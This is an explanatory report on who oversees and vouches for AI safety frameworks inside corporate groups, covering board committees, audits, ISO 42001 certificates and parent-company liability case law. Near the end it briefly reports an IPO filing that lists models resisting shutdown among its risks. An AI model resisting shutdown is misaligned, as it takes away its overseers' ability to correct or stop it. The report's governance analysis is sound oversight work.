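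- **Support and monitoring.** An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors or their equivalent, with outside help where appropriate, give the overseers evidence that the arrangements are adequate.

A signatory that follows this model in full is presumed to meet the requirement, but it can divide the jobs differently to suit its structure. It must give the people doing these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also commits to promoting a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk.

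Separating the second and third jobs is the most valuable part, because an executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model shouldn't be the only one deciding whether it is safe. Commitment 8 doesn't require any of these people to certify that the company followed its framework, but a group that had filled all four jobs would know whom to ask.

The commitment is harder to apply when the jobs are in different companies. If Lab signs the code, its head of research can own the risks of training the model, but App's head of product, who works outside Lab, controls the filter. Parent's internal auditors could provide the assurance, which might even be an advantage because they don't report to Lab's managers. Lab would need an agreement with Parent that gave the auditors access and required them to report to Lab's board as well.

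If Europe signs as the provider, its directors can handle oversight, but the people who could do the other jobs probably work for Lab and App. OpenAI leaves the same uncertainty in its framework, which lists a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Compliance Officer and other managers who may propose changes, but not which company employs them.

### Which board does the Joint Commitment mean?

Technology leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page pledge, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). President Trump also signed and called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House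 announced no way to enforce it.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team will make sure that the monitoring works and any problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Each company will also designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that the company deals with their findings.

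The quoted text doesn't specify which board in a group it means, but two details suggest Parent's. First, the commitment is about every company "training and deploying frontier models". In the example group, Lab trains the model and App deploys it, so only the group as a whole clearly does both. Second, the text uses the word "independent". American stock exchanges require listed companies to have independent directors, whereas the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are often managers from elsewhere in the group. A limited liability company, such as Google LLC or xAI LLC, doesn't need a board at all.

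Alphabet's board is therefore the natural candidate for Google. Google DeepMind's AGI Futures Council mixes Alphabet directors with Google managers, so it does not seem to be an independent committee of any board. Meta and Nvidia are simpler cases because each brand shares its name with a listed parent that has its own board.

The name of one signatory has changed since September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) shows that the White House listed SpaceX as a signatory when officials met the group on 3 December, whereas earlier reports had listed xAI. "SpaceX" could be shorthand for the renamed AI company, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. If the White House now regards SpaceX itself as the signatory, the committee should come from SpaceX's board, which has authority over both the AI company and X. SpaceX would then have joined a safety commitment,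 although xAI's own framework doesn't extend that commitment to SpaceX.

Parent's board is the better choice in the example group as well, because it can order Lab to retest the model and App to restore the filter. But it is further from the work than Lab's board, so the committee should hear directly from Lab's head of safety and App's head of product, without their chief executives deciding what to pass on. The sub-certificates, including any refusals, would be a good place to start.

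### The deadlines for auditors and boards

The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

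The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards it will presumably use. An early start could help, since an experienced auditor can point out standards that are too vague to test. But a firm that helps write the controls will later have to judge its own work, so a company would do better to use a different firm for each task. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditor to finish.

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* identifies several other gaps. The accord doesn't set auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they passed.

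The article also argues that a requirement for independent tests of a company's controls may last longer than rules prescribing the controls, because developers understand their systems better than regulators do and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. That is a reasonable argument for auditing, but it depends on the auditor's independence and access, which the accord leaves to the companies. Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was "a start", and its text raises the possibility of turning its steps into law.

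### OpenAI's committee above the operating companies

OpenAI already has a committee that resembles the one in the Joint Commitment. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it became an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee stayed with the non-profit when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the main for-profit company. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. It can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

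OpenAI's committee sits above the companies that build and sell the models, so it shouldn't matter which of them made the mistake. This is a good answer to the authority problem, because a committee of Lab's board could stop Lab from releasing a model but couldn't make App restore a filter.

Independence is less certain. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the for-profit company's board. The others had duties to both organisations, and a director who has just approved a sales plan may be reluctant to stop the product. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information, which reduces the risk that a chair who is not on that board will be uninformed.

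The committee still depends on staff for what it knows about the tests. OpenAI's 2026 framework describes regular legal and compliance reviews and an internal Safety Advisory Group that advises on whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Outside experts "may" contribute, so their involvement is optional. OpenAI will also assess the framework at least once a year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code. It doesn't promise to publish the assessment, and no named officer has to certify that the companies followed the framework.

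The Joint Commitment could refer to the board of the Foundation or the board of OpenAI Group PBC. The existing committee seems the obvious choice, because it already has power over the whole group. OpenAI could settle the question by stating publicly that it means this committee.

### Whose records will the auditor see?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California and New York have no such requirement. In the example group, only Lab could need an audit, and only if its model is large enough for these state laws to apply.

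An auditor with access only to Lab could confirm that it ran all 40 tests, but couldn't check a promise in Lab's framework that the filter stays on in every product. The auditor would need App's settings and records to check that. Lab can provide them if its licence to App includes a right of inspection, or if Parent orders App to cooperate. Lab should arrange this access before 2028, since an auditor who can't see the evidence should decline to give an opinion on that part of the framework.

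Parent could save money by using one auditor for both Illinois and the Joint Commitment. The auditor would also see the whole group, as long as the contract covered all four companies. The auditor's report should then give separate findings for each company, because an overall finding that "the group" had good controls could hide a bad one at App.

Parent's board committee should appoint the auditor and receive the full report, no matter who pays for the audit. If Lab's managers choose the auditor, they can decline to rehire it after a critical report.

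### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Customers may also see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for the system of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. An outside certification body audits this management system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers, and the certificate states this scope. If the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organisation" in the standard means only the part within the scope. A certificate could therefore cover one company, one office or a few products. For example, when Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, it listed four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers couldn't have relied on that certificate for other Amazon AI products.

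In the example group, App might obtain a certificate for "the development and operation of the customer chatbot". App could legitimately put the certificate on its website, but the auditors would have examined App's procedures for using the model, not Lab's procedures for training it. If Parent displayed the same certificate under the group's brand, customers could easily think it covered Lab.

The hospital should ask for the certificate and the statement of applicability, a document that lists the standard's controls and gives the organisation's reasons for leaving any out. It should check the company's legal name, the products in scope and the expiry date. Even a certificate that covers all four companies wouldn't prove that the model is safe or that the companies followed their safety framework, because the standard is about how an organisation manages AI in general.

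Following a standard is also different from being certified under it. In its framework, OpenAI names ISO 42001 only as an influence on its approach, but for information security it cites certification under a different standard, ISO 27001.

### How 12 frameworks scored on governance

Most published frameworks have given little detail on who checks that they are followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

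Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54% (the "peer ceiling").

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
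| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance has by far the largest gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. If so, most companies could improve fastest on governance, since they can appoint a risk officer without waiting for new research.

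Eight of the 12 frameworks scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Microsoft and Cohere scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. In a corporate group, Lab's head of safety and Parent's chief executive could therefore each believe the decision was theirs.

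The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it publishes or less. The criteria also test whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Some companies, including Meta, have since revised their frameworks.

The low scores support the researchers' view that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account, though they don't show that the companies lack internal checks. The study also scores each developer as a single provider, so a framework can earn marks for having a risk officer even if readers can't tell which company employs the officer or whether App has to follow their instructions.

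## What legal risk does a company take by vouching for its whole group?

A parent that vouches for its whole group takes two legal risks. If it claims to supervise its subsidiaries, people harmed by a subsidiary may be able to sue the parent for supervising badly or not at all. If the claim is false, regulators and investors may be able to take legal action over the statement, even without an accident. A parent that says nothing avoids most of the risk over false statements, but it can still be liable for harm if it ran the dangerous work.

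### A parent and a polluted chemical plant

Owning a company doesn't by itself make the owner liable for what the company does. The US Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary, Ott Chemical, to buy a chemical business near Muskegon, Michigan. Ott kept polluting the site, as the previous owner had. State officials later found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums. The federal government sued to recover cleanup costs under a 1980 law that makes anyone who operated a polluting facility pay.

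The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it owned all of Ott Chemical, chose its directors and put CPC officials in its top jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It held that a court could disregard the separation between the two companies if CPC had misused that separation, for example to commit fraud. Otherwise, CPC was liable only if it had itself helped run the plant, and controlling the company that owned the plant was not enough.

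A parent can monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable, because ordinary oversight doesn't count as running a plant. Courts also presume that a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The presumption weakens if the director does something plainly bad for the subsidiary but good for the parent.

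CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at its subsidiary Ott Chemical, but the trial judge found that he issued directives on how the subsidiary should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this was enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide.

In the example group, Parent's board could publish a framework for all four companies and read regular reports on it without going beyond ordinary oversight. Parent would take a bigger risk if its own safety chief, with no post at Lab, told Lab which tests to skip. The Court was interpreting a pollution law, which has no direct equivalent for AI models, but the principle that a company is responsible for what its own staff do applies far beyond pollution.

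### What *Vedanta* says about public claims to supervise

English law gives more weight to what a parent says in public. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019). About 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine, Konkola Copper Mines, and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that toxic waste from the mine had damaged their health and crops. The Zambian government had a significant minority stake in Konkola, but Vedanta had said in published materials that it had the same ultimate control as if it owned the whole company.

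LexBlog explains that the Court started from the position that a parent company's status shows only that it had an opportunity to intervene in its subsidiary's work. The parent's liability depends on how much, and in what way, it used that opportunity.

*Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) quotes a key passage on group-wide policies. Under that passage, a parent may owe a duty of care to outsiders if it takes active steps to make its subsidiaries follow a policy, through training, supervision and enforcement. It may also owe one if it publicly "holds itself out as exercising that degree of supervision and control", even if it does not actually do so. By failing to act, it may have abdicated a responsibility it had publicly accepted.

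"That degree" refers back to training, supervision and enforcement, so a parent that only announces a policy hasn't necessarily claimed to supervise anyone. The Court said "may" because it was deciding only whether the villagers could sue in England. Vedanta's published statements were enough to make the case arguable. The villagers would still have had to prove how far Vedanta had intervened at the mine, and Zambian law would determine whether that was enough. They would also have had to prove that Vedanta's carelessness had caused the damage.

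The case never got that far. The two companies later settled claims by more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*.

### Shell and the four routes to liability

The same court returned to the subject in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), in which about 42,500 Nigerians had sued Royal Dutch Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil leaks from pipelines (UK Supreme Court, *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)*). The Court of Appeal had stopped the case, partly because it thought a parent's group-wide policies could never create a duty of care by themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed and unanimously allowed the claim to proceed (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2021).

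The Court approved a list of four ways in which a parent could come to owe a duty of care. Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors, gives them as:

- taking over the management of the activity, or sharing it
- giving defective advice or issuing defective group-wide policies
- taking steps to put group-wide policies into practice
- claiming to exercise a particular degree of supervision and control.

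The Court found it arguable that Shell had shared in management and had put its policies into practice. It did not rule on defective policies or on public claims of control, according to ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)*. Of these routes to liability, public claims of control matter most for a parent's attestation.

Shell's internal documents helped the claimants because they showed that the group was organised by business and function as well as by company (39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies*). An AI group could be organised similarly. If one safety team approves releases for both Lab and App, an injured person could argue that Parent shares in managing them, regardless of who is responsible under the framework.

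The law firm Freshfields thinks policies may not be enough to establish a duty of care, but expects claimants to use them to get past the early stages of a case. Once a claim is heading for trial, Parent may have to hand over internal documents, and it has a stronger reason to settle.

Under a related rule in American negligence law, a company that undertakes to provide safety services for another can owe a duty to outsiders if its carelessness increases the danger, or if people rely on it and are harmed as a result. Being the parent company doesn't by itself determine whether that duty exists, either. But all of these rules developed around physical workplaces and pollution, so applying them to an AI safety framework is an inference.

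### Liability for a false statement

A false attestation can break the law even if the model never harms anyone. Several laws could apply, and they differ in who can enforce them and whether the speaker must have known the statement was false.

| Law | Who can act | What makes the statement unlawful | Must the speaker have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | It is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | No |
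| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state, and people who lost money or property | It is likely to deceive the public | No |
| US Rule 10b-5 on investor fraud | The securities regulator, and investors who traded | It is false or misleading about something important to investors | Yes, or have been reckless |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities, and consumers seeking remedies | It falsely claims a signature, or misleads consumers in another way | No |

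The FTC has taken action against companies that falsely claimed to belong to earlier versions of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It could do the same if a company falsely claimed to have signed an AI code. It normally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

California's suit against OpenAI may test how far general consumer law applies to safety promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's introduction doesn't specify whether those policies include the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical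 and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face.

The state uses "OpenAI" to mean both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so in the introduction it attributes the assurances to both without identifying which one made them. OpenAI could dispute that attribution for particular statements. But a parent that lets its group speak under one brand should expect claimants to treat the companies as one speaker.

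The potential penalties also grow with the number of companies. California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant, far more than the $1 million for a single violation of SB 53's ban on false safety statements. A court could also count the violations differently or impose a smaller penalty.

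### What investors can claim

Liability for investor fraud in the US depends heavily on which company made the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. An investment adviser that had helped write a fund's prospectus was therefore not liable as the maker of the statements in it. If Lab publishes a false attestation that Parent's staff drafted, Parent could argue that only Lab made it.

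Under a separate provision, a company that controls a person who committed securities fraud is also liable, unless it acted in good faith and didn't induce the fraud. Having Lab make the attestation therefore doesn't remove Parent's risk if Parent's managers knew the attestation was false.

Vague promises are harder to sue over, which gives companies a reason to make their attestations less precise, and so less useful. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders based on an ethics code that the chief executive had broken, because the code was mostly aspirational. By the same reasoning, "safety comes first in everything we do" is probably too vague to support a claim, while "Lab completed all 40 required tests before release" is a statement of fact that someone can prove false.

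In the filing for Anthropic's share offering, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, including models that resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a company warns investors about its models in one document and tells customers in another that it has them under control, a claimant can easily compare the two.

### False claims about a code in Europe

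The EU directive deals with codes more directly than the American laws do. It prohibits a trader from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. The ban has no exceptions, and an authority doesn't have to show that the claim affected anyone's decision.

In the example group, App would break this rule if it told consumers "we have signed the EU code" when only Lab had signed. The breach would be harder to prove if the public list showed only the group's brand.

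Signing a code and then breaking it is unlawful only under certain conditions. The trader must tell consumers that it is bound by the code, and the commitment it breaks must be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration. "We keep the filter on in every product" would probably be firm enough, but "we promote a healthy safety culture" would not. The breach must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't, such as buying a subscription. App could avoid this particular rule by signing the code without ever mentioning it to customers.

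A framework that one company writes for itself may not be a "code of conduct", which the directive defines as rules for traders who agree to be bound by them. But the directive also prohibits misleading consumers about the extent of a trader's commitments, and this prohibition could apply to such a framework.

A 2024 amendment to the directive bans a company from making an environmental claim about its entire business if the claim is true of only one activity. There is no matching ban for AI safety claims, so if Parent claimed that its whole group followed a framework when only Lab did, an authority would have to rely on the general rules and show that the claim was likely to influence consumers.

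The directive protects consumers, so it wouldn't directly help the hospital in Lyon. The hospital might have a claim under its contract with Europe, or under French law, which extends rules on misleading practices to dealings between businesses.

### Three versions of Parent's statement

Suppose App switches off its filter without telling anyone. A user in Manchester gets the chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas, and the gas injures several bystanders, who sue in England. Parent's shares trade in New York, and Europe sells the chatbot to French consumers.

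In one version, Parent has published a promise that all its companies follow the framework and that it checks their compliance. The bystanders can argue that Parent claimed to supervise App and then failed to do so, the argument *Vedanta* left open. They would still have to prove that proper checks would have found the missing filter in time. If Parent had never checked App at all, its statement was false from the start, and the FTC could act without proving that anyone at Parent had lied. Investors would have to show that Parent knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the statement caused them a loss. If Europe repeated the promise to consumers in its own advertising, French authorities could pursue Europe as well.

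Parent might instead publish a group policy and state clearly that each company is responsible for following it and that Parent doesn't check whether they do. That would largely remove the argument that Parent had claimed control. The statement would not help if Parent's safety chief approved every App release, because the bystanders could rely on what Parent actually did. They might also argue that the policy was defective, for example if it told App that products for scientists didn't need a filter. A disclaimer in small print also would not undo an advertisement's promise of safety "across our group".

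In the last case, only Lab makes a statement, and it truthfully says that it ran all 40 tests. Nobody can sue Parent for a promise it didn't make, and Lab hasn't lied about App. To hold Parent liable, the bystanders would have to show that it had taken over or shared in managing App's safety. If they couldn't, they could only bring claims against App and Lab, which might not be able to pay. This version is the safest for Parent, but it gives the hospital no assurance about the chatbot it uses.

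### Does liability discourage parents from signing?

Robert McCorquodale, who wrote the Cambridge University Press analysis and represented two organisations that intervened in *Vedanta*, warns that some companies may respond by not setting human rights and environmental standards for the whole group. The same could happen with AI safety. If Parent's lawyers tell the board that a group-wide promise could make Parent responsible for App's mistakes, the board may let Lab sign alone.

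Some invented figures show when that advice would be sound. Suppose an accident with App's chatbot has a 2% chance of happening each year and would lead to claims of $10 billion. Parent is already involved in App's releases, so if an accident happens, it has a 20% chance of having to pay even if it says nothing. Its expected loss is $40 million a year. If it promises to supervise App, that 20% chance rises to 30%. But if the promise makes Parent check the filter properly, and this halves the chance of an accident, its expected loss falls to $30 million a year.

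Declining to vouch for the group may therefore be a poor way to save money if the parent already controls it. The parent can still be sued over what it did, and it loses the pressure a promise would create to exercise that control well. Vouching for the group without checking that it complies would be the worst choice, with an expected loss of $60 million before any penalty for deception.

The argument for silence is much stronger for a parent that truly stays out of its subsidiaries' work. If such a parent had only a 5% chance of paying, its expected loss would be $10 million, even with the higher accident rate. The law can therefore reward a parent for doing nothing about safety, and pointing out the risks of silence doesn't answer that objection.

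However, probably few parents of leading AI developers could stay out of the developer's decisions, because in many groups the parent will pay for the computing power and decide whether to release a model. If the independent committee promised in the September 2026 White House pledge sits on the parent's board, the parent could hardly claim that it supervises nothing. A US court might still treat the committee's work as ordinary oversight, which *Bestfoods* protects, but an English court could be more willing to let a claim go to trial.

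A company that says nothing can still be sued, as the Grok lawsuits show. Claimants vary in which of a group's companies they name. Florida's deceptive-practices suit against OpenAI names five of its companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land (2026). In November 2026, four non-profits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026) names Google LLC but not Alphabet, two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies but not SpaceX itself, and, for Meta, the listed parent.

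The non-profits open with the danger of the technology rather than broken promises, and they cite the companies' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew about it. One warning, in Anthropic's share-offering documents, is that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. If so, Parent can't simply insure against the worst claims. It can reduce the legal risk of vouching for the group by promising only checks that it has the staff and authority to carry out, and by correcting its statement as soon as App stops cooperating.
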